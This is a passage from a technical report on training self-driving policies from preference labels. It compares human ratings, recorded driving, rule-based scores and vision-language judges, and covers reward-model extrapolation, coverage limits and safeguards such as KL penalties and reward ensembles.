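Raters will prefer the harder braking in all three pairs. But at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the car could move about 2.9 metres across in the 1.08 seconds before it reached the crate, enough to miss a crate one metre wide if the next lane is empty. None of the labels covers swerving. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the three comparisons fit equally well whether the reward model gives swerving a reward of −10 or +10, so the actual reward depends on what the network learned from other scenes. Asking 100 raters would make the preference for hard braking more certain but provide no information about swerving. Adding a fourth trajectory that swerves would give raters three new pairs to compare, and they could check whether the lane was empty.

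The software may not generate a swerve because it learned from drivers who rarely needed one. Waymo's sampling of varied trajectories only helps if the software has generated a swerve. Sun and colleagues found a Waymo scene in which the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist but the trajectory with the top score of 10 did not. In another scene, the recorded car waited for the full 5 seconds while the top-scoring trajectory moved slowly into the intersection. They consider both top-scoring trajectories dangerous, and note that the rated trajectories sometimes don't include what the recorded driver did.

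A test on a real vehicle had the same restriction. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes six trials in which a van, with a safety operator at the wheel, approached a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. At each decision, a program used a world model to choose between continuing and braking, and the operator's action counted as correct. Once the dummy had started to cross, the program chose to brake every time with the new model and 30% of the time with Vista. This is good evidence that the new model can be used to tell a dangerous action from a safe one, but the program could not choose to steer round the dummy.

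A fixed list of actions ensures that raters judge every action on it. In *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), people marked each of 10 standard actions as safe, unsafe or reasonable in every scene. However, these actions are too broad to show how sharply to steer. Raters should also be able to reject every candidate, as Cao and colleagues' labellers could, because a scene with no acceptable trajectory needs new ones. With Beck and colleagues' steering wheel, the critic could instead point towards a path that nobody had driven or generated.

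## Using machine-made feedback in place of human labels

A program can compare far more trajectories than people can. Suppose a developer wants 16 comparisons for each of 100,000 scenes, and a person needs one minute for each:

100,000 scenes × 16 comparisons × 1 minute = 1.6 million minutes ≈ 26,700 hours

At the $25 an hour assumed earlier, paying one rater per pair would cost about $667,000. A program can label the pairs for the cost of computing and repeat the labeling whenever the policy changes, so the labels stay up to date. It can score a trajectory that ends in a crash without putting anyone at risk, and it gives the same pair the same label every time.

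Human labels are also far from perfect, since raters disagree with one another and misjudge speeds. But a program that makes labels tends to repeat an error in every similar scene, so adding more labels reinforces the error. A developer could tolerate many random errors, because they would average out over a large number of labels. How serious the repeated errors are depends on whether the labels come from recordings of human driving, from rules or from another model.

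### Ranking by closeness to recorded driving

A recording already shows what a person chose to do in a scene. Tian and Goel, working at Waymo and the University of California, Berkeley, used this to rank a model's own outputs without asking anyone. Their model generates traffic, with up to 128 road users in a scene, and had already learned to imitate recorded traffic. The method has five steps:

1. From one second of recorded traffic, the model generates 64 versions of the next eight seconds, called rollouts.
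2. At each time step, a program describes every road user with five numbers: whether it has collided, its distance from the road boundary, its clearance from other road users, its control effort and its speed.
3. The program measures how far these numbers are from those in the recording, using a method called optimal transport.
4. It ranks the rollouts by this distance and pairs the 16 nearest with the 16 farthest, leaving out the 32 in the middle.
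5. Training with a relative of DPO makes the nearer rollout in each pair more likely relative to the farther one.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of things into another, such as piles of earth into holes of the same total size. Here the program matches time steps in the rollout with time steps in the recording. The cost of a match is the difference between their five numbers, with a weight of 10 for collisions, 5 for the road boundary, 2 for clearance and 1 each for control effort and speed. The distance adds up the costs for all road users:

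distance = sum of (share matched × cost of the match)

For example, suppose a recorded car travels at 10, 5 and 10 metres per second over three steps, and the generated car travels at 10, 10 and 5. A step-by-step comparison gives errors of 0, 5 and 5. Optimal transport matches the slow step with the slow step, so the distance in speed is zero. This avoids penalising a car for doing the right thing slightly late. But the formula has no term for time, so speed alone can't show whether a car slowed down before or after a pedestrian crossing. That information has to come from the collision and clearance numbers.

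After training, the model's realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739. This benchmark score measures how probable the recorded traffic is, as estimated from 32 of the model's rollouts. The score for following the map improved most, from 0.815 to 0.867, while the score for interactions between road users rose only from 0.778 to 0.786.

Realism depended heavily on how Tian and Goel measured distance, and it fell to 0.714 when they ranked rollouts by the average distance between positions. The rejected rollouts also mattered, since training the model to imitate only the nearest rollouts gave a realism of 0.723 and made the bad rollouts more likely along with the good ones.

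A simpler method treats the recording as preferable to every rollout. It scored 0.720, slightly below the starting point. The model already assigned a high probability to the recordings, so it could satisfy the training objective without learning which of its own rollouts were better. In a related experiment, a network trained to tell recordings from rollouts relied heavily on smoothness. It gave an unrealistic but smooth scene an 88% chance of being preferred, and a more humanlike scene with zigzag paths only 19%.

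The experiments on data size are the best argument for cheap labels. The over-optimisation mentioned earlier occurred with an average of half a pair per training scene. With more pairs, moving the same distance from the starting model brought a larger improvement, although moving too far still reduced realism. A developer who can afford only a few human labels per scene may therefore do worse than one with many rougher labels.

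These results show that the method makes traffic more realistic by one measure, which uses the same features as the distance that produced the labels. Nobody rated the final traffic. Tian and Goel concede that the relationship between their distance and human preference is "not strictly monotonic", so people would not always prefer a rollout that is closer to the recording. The labels needed no raters, but engineers still had to decide what good driving consists of, and the method depends heavily on the five features they chose. Realism fell to 0.710 with only the progress feature and to 0.705 with only the comfort feature.

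For a self-driving car, *DriveCritic* allows a more direct check. Its expert compared the recorded driver's path with an alternative in 1,166 test pairs. A program that always chose the recorded path would have agreed with the expert on 912 pairs, or 78%. Agreement would have been 92% where the choice was between keeping to the lane and making progress, but only 60% where the recorded driver had simply made less progress than the alternative. The researchers chose these pairs because fixed rules often misjudge them, so the figures may not hold for ordinary driving.

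Recordings can therefore supply comparisons for every scene in the logs, including those no rater has seen. They can't supply comparisons for scenes no car recorded, and 1.6 million comparisons from dry roads contain no information about flooded ones. Even a recording of a rare event usually shows only one response. If the driver braked for a fallen crate when swerving would have been equally safe, ranking by distance from the recorded path may mark the swerve as worse.

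### Turning rule scores into preferences

Rules can judge a trajectory that no driver ever chose. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, simulates a car's plan for 4 seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays in the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. Researchers usually report the result out of 100. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a car that leaves the drivable area scores 0 even if the ride is comfortable.

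*DriveDPO* uses this score to make preference pairs. Its policy chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories. For each training scene, a program calculates the PDMS of every trajectory and how close the trajectory is to the recorded driver's path. NAVSIM has about 103,000 training samples, so the program calculates roughly 840 million PDMS values. The policy first learns to favour trajectories that do well on both measures.

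Next, the program samples 1,024 trajectories from the policy and picks the one with the best combined score as the winner. The loser is the trajectory closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. It usually looks like human driving but hits something or leaves the road. The policy can then learn from a good and a bad trajectory that look alike, a contrast missing from recordings of safe driving.

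| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the recorded driver | 97.6 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rule scores | 95.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, followed by DPO | 98.5 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

The policy that learned from rules alone made the most progress but drove more aggressively and caused more collisions. Adding human recordings improved its score on the same rules it had learned from. The final PDMS also depended on which trajectory the program chose as the loser in each pair, and was 89.3 when it paired the best trajectory with the worst.

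The advantage was smaller in closed-loop testing. On Bench2Drive, the policy succeeded on 30.62% of routes, against 30.00% for the best older method in the comparison. The results don't include the policy before DPO, so they don't show how much the preference pairs improved closed-loop driving.

*DriveDPO* keeps only one pair from each set of 1,024 samples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use more of the available trajectories by labelling each one separately as good or bad. Their policy generates 256 candidates. A program keeps the 64 closest to the recorded driver and gives each a reward based on the rule scores and its closeness to human driving. Trajectories with a reward above −0.6 count as good and those below −1.0 as bad. Those in between serve as a reference group.

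Training then uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need paired trajectories. It measures how much each trajectory's probability has changed since the start of fine-tuning and compares that with the average change in the reference group. Good trajectories should end up above this average and bad ones below it. PDMS rose from 88.3 to 89.6. However, Chen and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the rewards at the same time and report no version without KTO, so the experiment does not separate the effect of KTO from that of the direct reward training.

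Both methods use the same rules to make the labels and to test the result. A higher PDMS shows that the policy has learned the rules, but people may still dislike its driving. *DriveDPO* acknowledges that the design of the rules and the precision of the simulator limit its preferences.

Rule-based scores can penalise reasonable driving. NAVSIM's extended score, EPDMS, adds a lane-keeping rule that a car fails by staying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over 2 seconds, even if it is passing a stopped van. According to *DriveCritic*, trained human drivers average only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1 on EPDMS, mainly because they leave the lane centre or slow down when the situation calls for it.

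A missing rule can reverse a preference. Suppose deep water covers the lane ahead. PDMS has no term for water, so a car that drives into it at normal speed can score 100. A car that brakes smoothly and covers only 40% of the expected distance scores (5 × 0.4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 75 out of 100. The program would therefore label driving into the water as the better choice. In *DriveDPO*, closeness to a recorded driver who stopped could correct the label, but only if the logs contained such a driver. Rule scores supply the collision examples that recordings lack, but they don't cover hazards for which nobody wrote a rule.

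### Learning without human trajectories

Some researchers have removed human trajectories from training. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner using only real camera images and rule-based rewards. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, adds closed-loop training in simulation.

The team first trained a teacher policy, starting from random weights, in simulated scenes taken from 922,703 recordings. The policy receives the exact positions of other road users. The simulator ran up to 196,608 drives at once on 96 graphics processors, each drive lasting up to 22 seconds. Training took 2,400 updates and about 21 hours. If every update used a full set of 22-second drives, the teacher gained roughly 330 years of driving experience, more than a fleet of supervised cars could realistically provide in that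 time.

At each step, the teacher's reward combines penalties for serious safety events, a one-off bonus for reaching its goal, and the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2.

A second policy with only four cameras then learned to imitate the teacher. It proposed 64 trajectories, and training moved the closest one nearer to the teacher's path. A separate part of the network learned to predict each proposal's rule scores and selected the best proposal. With 237,000 additional simulated scenes, the camera policy reached a PDMS of 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers.

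| NAVSIM measure | Recorded human drivers | Camera policy |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The policy's advantage comes entirely from progress, and it did worse than the human drivers on all three safety measures. The test favours the humans on collisions, because the surrounding traffic moves as it did when they drove. The team shows scenes in which the human hesitated or stayed stopped on a clear road while the policy drove on. But greater progress isn't always better driving. In the progress-only pairs from *DriveCritic*, the expert preferred the slower human path 60% of the time.

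In the experiments, the teacher helped by supplying trajectories for alternative routes, which the recordings lacked because each showed only the route the driver took. In a smaller version of the system, training on recorded human trajectories gave a PDMS of 93.92, and training on the teacher's trajectories for the original routes gave 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 when the team also changed the teacher's goal in each scene, for example to a turn at the next junction.

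The added simulated scenes helped most in the harder tests. On a difficult NAVSIM set, EPDMS rose from 51.5 to 57.1. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark reconstructed from real scenes, the average score rose from 39.4 to 46.6, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier method. The policy scored 81.9 on easy HUGSIM scenarios, but only 24.7 on hard ones and 27.6 on extreme ones, where labels are also hardest to obtain.

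*DriveZero* still depends on human driving for its starting scenes and goals. In the benchmark training, pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, and other vehicles either did the same or followed simple rules. The simulator calculates the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which uses speed and steering angle but leaves out tyre grip, so no amount of practice in it can teach the policy that a car takes longer to stop on ice. Xiaomi has run a version of the teacher on a small fleet in dense city traffic, but the report gives no failure rates for these drives.

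### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, may recognise a flooded road or a police officer's gesture without a rule for either. A developer could show it two trajectories and ask which is better. *DriveJudge* tested this on the 862 *DriveCritic* test pairs left after removing the ambiguous ones.

| Method | Agreement with human preference |
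|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 55.5% |
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Closeness to the recorded driver | 70.5% |
| *DriveCritic*, trained as a judge | 76.3% |
| *DriveJudge*, trained as a judge | 82.8% |

The two general models did little better than chance on these difficult pairs, and worse than the rule of choosing whatever the recorded driver did. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to measure that before training a policy on their answers.

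Clear instructions can make a large difference to how well a model's labels match an expert's. *DriveCritic* gave GPT-5 instructions based on guidelines written while the test pairs were being labelled. GPT-5 then matched the expert on 82% of the pairs that differed only in progress. This figure is not directly comparable with the 55.2% above, because the pairs and the prompts differed. *DriveCritic* used GPT-5 to label 1,938 similar training pairs and assumed that the human path was better in the other 2,626. The expert labelled only the 1,166 test pairs. Developers could divide the work the same way, with people writing the guidelines and checking a sample while a model labels the rest.

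*DriveJudge* uses a vision-language model for a narrower task. The model uses camera images and a top-down view to select which of seven rules apply, and ordinary software then calculates the scores. For example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule when a car moves into the opposite lane to pass roadworks. This division suits vision-language models because they are better at interpreting a situation than at measuring whether a car is 40 or 60 centimetres from the centre of its lane.

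Training this judge took a lot of human work. People watched 10,732 driving segments in which the human driver had scored poorly on the rules, and said whether the driving was reasonable. The researchers cut these segments into 33,577 two-second windows. When people had called the driving reasonable but a rule scored it low, the model learned to switch off that rule in similar scenes. Further training on preference pairs raised the smaller version's agreement from 58.8% to 80.6%.

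At an assumed minute per segment, the annotation would take about 180 hours, far less than the 26,700 hours for 1.6 million comparisons. Once trained, the judge can also score any number of policies, so a modest number of human labels can produce a very large number of machine labels. This may be the best argument for model judges. But the judge's accuracy was still rising almost in proportion to the amount of annotated data, so more human labels would probably have improved it further.

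Machine-made feedback is also often wrong about bad driving. In a test on 1,083 windows, 23.3% of which showed unreasonable driving, *DriveJudge* would score a randomly chosen reasonable window above an unreasonable one 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 would do so 49% of the time, no better than chance. At one threshold it still classified 76.7% of windows correctly, but a program that called every window reasonable would have matched that accuracy. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could therefore miss a judge's failure to detect dangerous driving.

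Training a policy to maximise a judge's score exposes the judge's errors more than these tests do. Suppose a judge gives a very high score to one bad trajectory in 100. If a policy generates 64 bad trajectories for a scene, and the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets such a score, and training would then make that trajectory more likely. *DriveJudge* was tested only in open loop, and the paper leaves its use as a reward to future work. *VL-DPO* (2026) fine-tunes a driving model on a vision-language model's choices and measures the result with Waymo's RFS, which relies on human ratings rather than the model that supplied the labels.

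Even a good judge may be unable to express the right preference when a rule is missing. In the flooded-road example, *DriveJudge* could switch off the progress rule so that a car would no longer lose points for stopping, but it can't add a rule about water. The car that stops and the car that drives in would both get full marks until someone wrote that rule or labelled the pair.

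## Training on the labels and what carries over to other conditions

A reward model trained on human judgements doesn't need a written rule for each hazard. It gives a score to any trajectory in any scene, including kinds of scene that no rater has judged. It scores those by extrapolating from the labelled scenes. Features that went with approval in the labelled scenes raise the score, and features that went with disapproval lower it, whether or not they still indicate good or bad driving in the new condition.

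### How reward models extrapolate

Extrapolation can produce the right answer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options, the second halfway between the other two, in which a linear model can learn to favour the best option even though the data leave it out. For driving, suppose a crate lies ahead on a dry road and raters prefer firm braking to gentle braking. If firm braking is halfway between gentle and hard braking, a linear reward model gives hard braking twice the advantage over gentle braking that firm braking has, although nobody rated hard braking. The model is right on that road. On an icy bend, hard braking could make the car slide into the next lane, but a model trained only on dry roads might give it the same high score.

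Optimisation makes such errors worse because it favours trajectories that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy proposes eight equally good trajectories for a scene. Four resemble labelled driving, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other four are unfamiliar, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, an unfamiliar trajectory gets the highest score about 91% of the time. On average, the reward model overrates the top-scoring unfamiliar trajectory by about 2.1. Training then makes that kind of trajectory more likely.

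GRPO can also turn a negligible difference in score into a strong training signal. In a condition with no labels, a reward model might give four trajectories almost the same reward, such as 5.00, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.01. GRPO's relative scores are then −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 2, 2, 8 and 8. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar amplification in a model that generates driving video, trained on five unusual scenarios that included a vehicle rolling over and one spinning on the spot. When a reward model scored each candidate separately, training sometimes produced visual artefacts that raised the score. Rewards based on comparisons between candidates gave more realistic vehicles. The experiment tested how the video looked, so it is only indirect evidence about driving decisions.

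### The coverage condition

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets express the problem as the ratio of how often the trained policy meets a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. When the ratio is high, a model can do well on the labelled data and badly in use.

Suppose a developer labels randomly chosen driving in which 0.03% of scenes are hazards, roughly the share Waymo found in its logs, and then tests the policy on a set in which 5% are. Hazards are then about 167 times as common in the test as in the labelled data. If the reward model's squared error can't exceed 1 in any scene, and the model is as wrong as possible in every hazard, the hazards add 0.0003 to its average squared error on the labelled data and 0.05 in the test. The developer would be unlikely to notice an increase of 0.0003, and a check on 5,000 held-out comparisons would include only one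 or two hazards.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) derives a limit on the error for reward models that are linear in a set of features. Leaving out smaller terms, it has this form:

loss in policy quality ≤ constant × √(d/n) × coverage term

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. The coverage term is large when a good policy depends on features that rarely differed between the two trajectories in a labelled pair. For example, one feature might record whether the car enters deep water. If the two trajectories differ on it in only 0.03% of pairs, the limit on the error for that feature is √(1/0.0003) ≈ 58 times as high as for a feature that differs in every pair. A pair in which both cars drive into the water doesn't help, because the feature has the same value for both.

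For more general reward models, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures coverage by how far a reward model can be wrong about the new policy while still fitting the labels. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out the formula, which in simplified form is:

coverage coefficient = largest value of (average error on the new policy's trajectories / root mean squared error on the labelled pairs)

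The maximum covers every reward model that the developer's chosen type of model can represent. A neural network with millions of weights can fit the labels and still be wrong elsewhere in more ways than a model with four weights can. But the guarantee assumes that the chosen type can represent the true reward, so it doesn't cover a four-weight model that lacks a feature for water.

Song and colleagues give a simpler version, in which C is the largest ratio between the probability that the new policy gives to a response and the probability that the starting policy gave to it:

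loss in policy quality = O(C × √ε)

The reward model's mean squared error on responses from the starting policy is ε. In driving, a response would be a trajectory for a given scene, so this theorem applies to unfamiliar trajectories in familiar scenes. The example with a ratio of 167 uses the same reasoning for a change in how often scenes occur.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs stronger coverage than methods that sample from the policy during training. Suppose a starting policy brakes in half its samples, swerves in the other half and never mounts the pavement. Raters prefer braking to swerving. One trained policy brakes 75% of the time and swerves 25%. Another brakes 60% of the time, swerves 20% and mounts the pavement 20%. Both have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of braking to swerving, which is three to one in each case. A method that samples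 from the current policy would generate the pavement manoeuvre and penalise it as a departure from the starting policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a result for learning from recorded actions and rewards, in which the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If the best policy visits situations that never appear in the data, the ratio is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. A policy trained without examples of flooded roads at night may still drive well on one, but only if it happens to extrapolate correctly.

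### TrajHF

Li and colleagues' work on their method, TrajHF, shows how tuning a policy on one driving style affected the rest of its driving. The team used the takeovers described earlier to write rules and train models to find more scenes where style matters. Software then picked the frames in which the car began to change speed or direction, and inspectors checked a random sample. The resulting dataset contains 4,489 clips and 78,041 frames of driving labelled "aggressive".

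TrajHF rewards closeness to the recorded trajectory, weighting the average distance along the path and the distance at its end equally. A path that strays far from the recording can't score highly. The reward can be computed only in scenes with a preferred recording, so any effect in other scenes comes from changes to the policy network.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of the policy and also tested them on ordinary scenes outside the preference dataset. The mean error averages over all the trajectories the policy sampled for a scene, while the best-of-samples error uses only the closest one.

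| Test scenes | Policy | Mean error | Best-of-samples error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before tuning | 1.04 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | Supervised tuning | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Aggressive | Before tuning | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Aggressive | Supervised tuning | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Aggressive | Reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

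Reinforcement learning reduced the mean error even on ordinary scenes, where supervised tuning on the same data increased it. But the error of the best sample rose and the samples became less diverse, because the policy concentrated on fewer kinds of trajectory. For example, if tuning changed the errors of four samples from 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the mean would fall from 1.05 to 0.90, but the lowest error would rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

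The loss of diversity could matter in rare conditions. TrajHF generates a pool of candidate trajectories and filters out unsuitable ones before choosing a plan. If tuning has removed an unusual but necessary swerve from the pool, filtering can't restore it. Li and colleagues don't break their results down by weather, light or type of hazard, so the results don't directly show how often this happens.

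Raters judged the tuned policy at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for supervised tuning. The 75% includes ties, so it doesn't show how often the tuned policy won outright. The researchers also selected the 199 test clips by hand because the original policy clearly departed from the desired style in them, which left plenty of room for improvement. The five raters judged how well the driving matched the aggressive style, so their answers don't show that it was safer. The experiment also doesn't establish that the method would work for defensive driving.

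TrajHF scored a PDMS of 94.0 in a separate test on NAVSIM. Li and colleagues didn't pretrain on Li Auto's recordings for that test, and they didn't compare results with and without human feedback.

### Poutine

The policy that won the 2025 Waymo challenge learned from very few human labels. For *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict recorded trajectories, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes, with captions written by a larger model. They then fine-tuned it with GRPO on the 479 validation frames that Waymo's raters had scored. The reward was RFS plus a term for correct trajectory formatting.

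On Waymo's hidden test set, RFS rose from 7.91 (second place) before this last step to 7.99 (first place) after it. At 10 minutes per trajectory, the slowest rate in the earlier budget, raters would have needed only about 240 hours to score the three trajectories in each of the 479 frames.

The policy could learn from so few labels partly because RFS can score any number of new trajectories in a rated scene. At each training step, the policy generated eight trajectories per frame, and a program compared them with the rated ones. Over 2,000 steps, each frame was used roughly 17 to 134 times, depending on whether the reported batch size of 32 counts trajectories or frames. A policy could easily memorise 479 scenes with that much repetition, so Rowe and colleagues also trained on 416 frames and tested on the other 63. RFS improved on the held-out frames too. In contrast, training on few automatic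 rankings made Tian and Goel's traffic model worse.

Still, the 0.08 gain from human ratings on the test set is small on a scale from 4 to 10, and the researchers report one test score per model, with no repeated training runs. Training on both sets of recordings contributed much more, raising the original vision-language model's score on the validation frames from 5.59 to 8.12. Without the Japanese recordings the score was 7.95, so adding them raised it by 0.17, about twice the gain from the human ratings. The comparison is rough because the two gains were measured on different frames.

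Xu and colleagues cite Poutine as evidence that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test metric. They compare it with AutoVLA, which scored 7.56 with a reward based on distance from the recorded path. But Poutine had already scored 7.91 before any training with the RFS reward, so most of the difference in their scores must come from something else, such as their training recordings or captions.

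Poutine's reward was also its test metric, and the researchers collected no new human ratings to check whether people prefer the tuned policy's driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way may overfit to a metric's thresholds.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways to exploit RFS. The score is based on a plan's positions at only 3 and 5 seconds, so the positions between those times can become implausible without lowering it. It also takes the best result from up to three rated trajectories, so a policy can overfit to whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. For training, the researchers evaluated the plan every second and used a weighted average instead of the best result. The weights depend only on the human scores, so the policy can't change them by moving closer to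 one path.

This average can penalise a good alternative. If two widely separated paths have scores of 10 and 8, and the setting that controls the weights is 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A plan that follows the first path earns about 8.8, but one that follows the second earns only about 1, although raters liked it almost as much. A lower setting would reduce the gap, and the choice of setting matters for preserving the diversity that TrajHF lost.

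*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used Waymo's labels more cautiously, training on 120 rated frames and keeping 358 for comparing methods. Its controller adjusts one guidance weight and leaves the driving model fixed, which limits how much the labels can affect the driving. If scores vary equally from frame to frame, an average over 358 frames is about 2.4 times as precise as one over 63.

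Poutine's result is good evidence that a few hundred labels can improve a well-pretrained policy on new scenes of similar kinds. Some of the test scenes came from cities that were missing from the labelled frames. But Waymo selected the training and test scenes using the same 11 categories, and Rowe and colleagues report only the overall gain, so a policy could gain 0.08 on average and still get worse in snow.

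### Staying near the starting policy

Many methods for improving a trained driving policy add a penalty for moving away from it, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *LEASE* (2024) gives a theoretical reason: training needs fewer preference labels when the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data.

Li and colleagues tested this directly by changing the weight on the term that preserves the original policy's behaviour and measuring the results in the aggressive test scenes.

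| Weight | Mean error | Best-of-samples error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

At a weight of 0.1, the policy achieved about 85% of the largest reduction in mean error while keeping all its diversity, and its best samples improved slightly. Li and colleagues used 0.001 for their main results, including the comparison by human raters. For a developer worried about rare conditions, 0.1 looks like the better starting point, although human raters did not evaluate that version.

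An average penalty can still permit a large change in the probability of one manoeuvre. Suppose training raises the probability of a dangerous swerve from one in a million to one in 100, a factor of 10,000, and reduces the probability of all other trajectories in proportion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be only about 0.08. Song and colleagues show mathematically that a limit on divergence can leave the coverage ratio exponentially large.

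Rare scenes also have little influence on a penalty averaged over ordinary driving. The same network handles all scenes, so an update that makes the car overtake more boldly on dry roads may have the same effect on wet ones. If the training scenes include almost no wet roads, those few scenes will add too little to the average penalty to prevent this.

The developer can calculate the penalty on scenes without human labels. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, combines DPO on labelled pairs with a penalty on fresh samples from the current policy. On a text summarisation task, it raised the share of outputs that GPT-4 preferred from 42.2% to 46.4% with a smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a larger one, and it reduced divergence from the starting policy in both cases. HyPO sampled on prompts from its training set, but a driving developer could add unlabelled scenes from every cell of the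 coverage table. This would keep the policy from changing much in those cells, but it wouldn't fix anything the starting policy did badly.

### Reward ensembles and pessimism

A developer can train several reward models from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a warning that their scores may be unreliable. In a pessimistic version, each trajectory receives the lowest score that any model gives it. For example, if three reward models score two plans for an icy road, each plan receives the lowest of its three scores.

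| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Slow down early | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |

Averaging the reward models' scores favours keeping speed, while using the lowest score favours slowing down. Theory supports this caution, since the guarantee in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* applies to a pessimistic policy. But pessimism can also lead to rejecting a swerve that is unfamiliar but correct, and it gives no protection when all the reward models make the same mistake. According to Song and colleagues, the pessimistic algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also requires too much computation to be practical for large models.

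The clearest experiment comes from simulated robots. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, found that reward models overfit when labels are scarce because the usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. They trained the reward model as if each label had a small chance, ε, of being wrong. This gives the gap a finite target:

target gap = ln((1 - ε)/ε)

If ε is 0.1, the target is about 2.2. STAR also keeps the policy close to a cautious value estimate that counts only actions the policy has already tried. On six tasks, including walking and opening a window, STAR averaged 94% of the performance of conventional reinforcement learning with the true reward, compared with 70% for the best competing method.

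A program supplied consistent labels for those tests, whereas people rating driving often disagree. Every method in the comparison used an ensemble of three reward models, so the results show the benefit of STAR's two restraints but not of the ensemble. To find out whether an ensemble helps, a developer would have to compare it with a single reward model on driving labels from conditions left out of training.

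### Reweighting rare conditions

The developer can also give rare labels more weight in the training loss. In the earlier example, hazards make up 0.03% of labels and 5% of the test, so each hazard label needs about 167 times its original weight to match the test. The reward model then can't reach a low loss by fitting only ordinary driving.

Giving rare hazards more weight does not add new judgements about them. A set of 10,000 labels would contain only three hazards, and each of those three labels would count about 175 times as much as an ordinary one. If raters are right 80% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three is wrong. The uneven weights also make estimates noisier, so the 10,000 labels would give about the same statistical precision as 1,080 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no labels.

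Neither Li and colleagues nor Rowe and colleagues tested reweighting by driving condition. Reweighting makes most sense as a moderate correction once each important condition has a few dozen labels. With fewer than that, buying more labels is a better use of money.

### Relabelling after each round

To avoid failures like the one in Pong, the developer can collect new judgements on the policy's latest trajectories. TakeAD did this for driving, and its gains extended to a separate benchmark, but its supervisor was a program, so collecting new feedback took little human effort.

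The developer also has to update the rewards in old data. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) drew new comparison pairs as a traffic-control policy learned, and recalculated the rewards of all stored experience after each update to the reward model. Otherwise, the policy would learn partly from scores that the latest reward model would no longer give. A language model supplied the preferences in this study. Recalculating rewards requires no raters, but it also adds no human judgement about new conditions.

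Repeated feedback is still uncommon in driving. Yang and colleagues note that developers mostly use takeovers and other failures as a fixed dataset for one stage of training. They recommend testing each new policy on the same kinds of difficult cases where the previous one failed.

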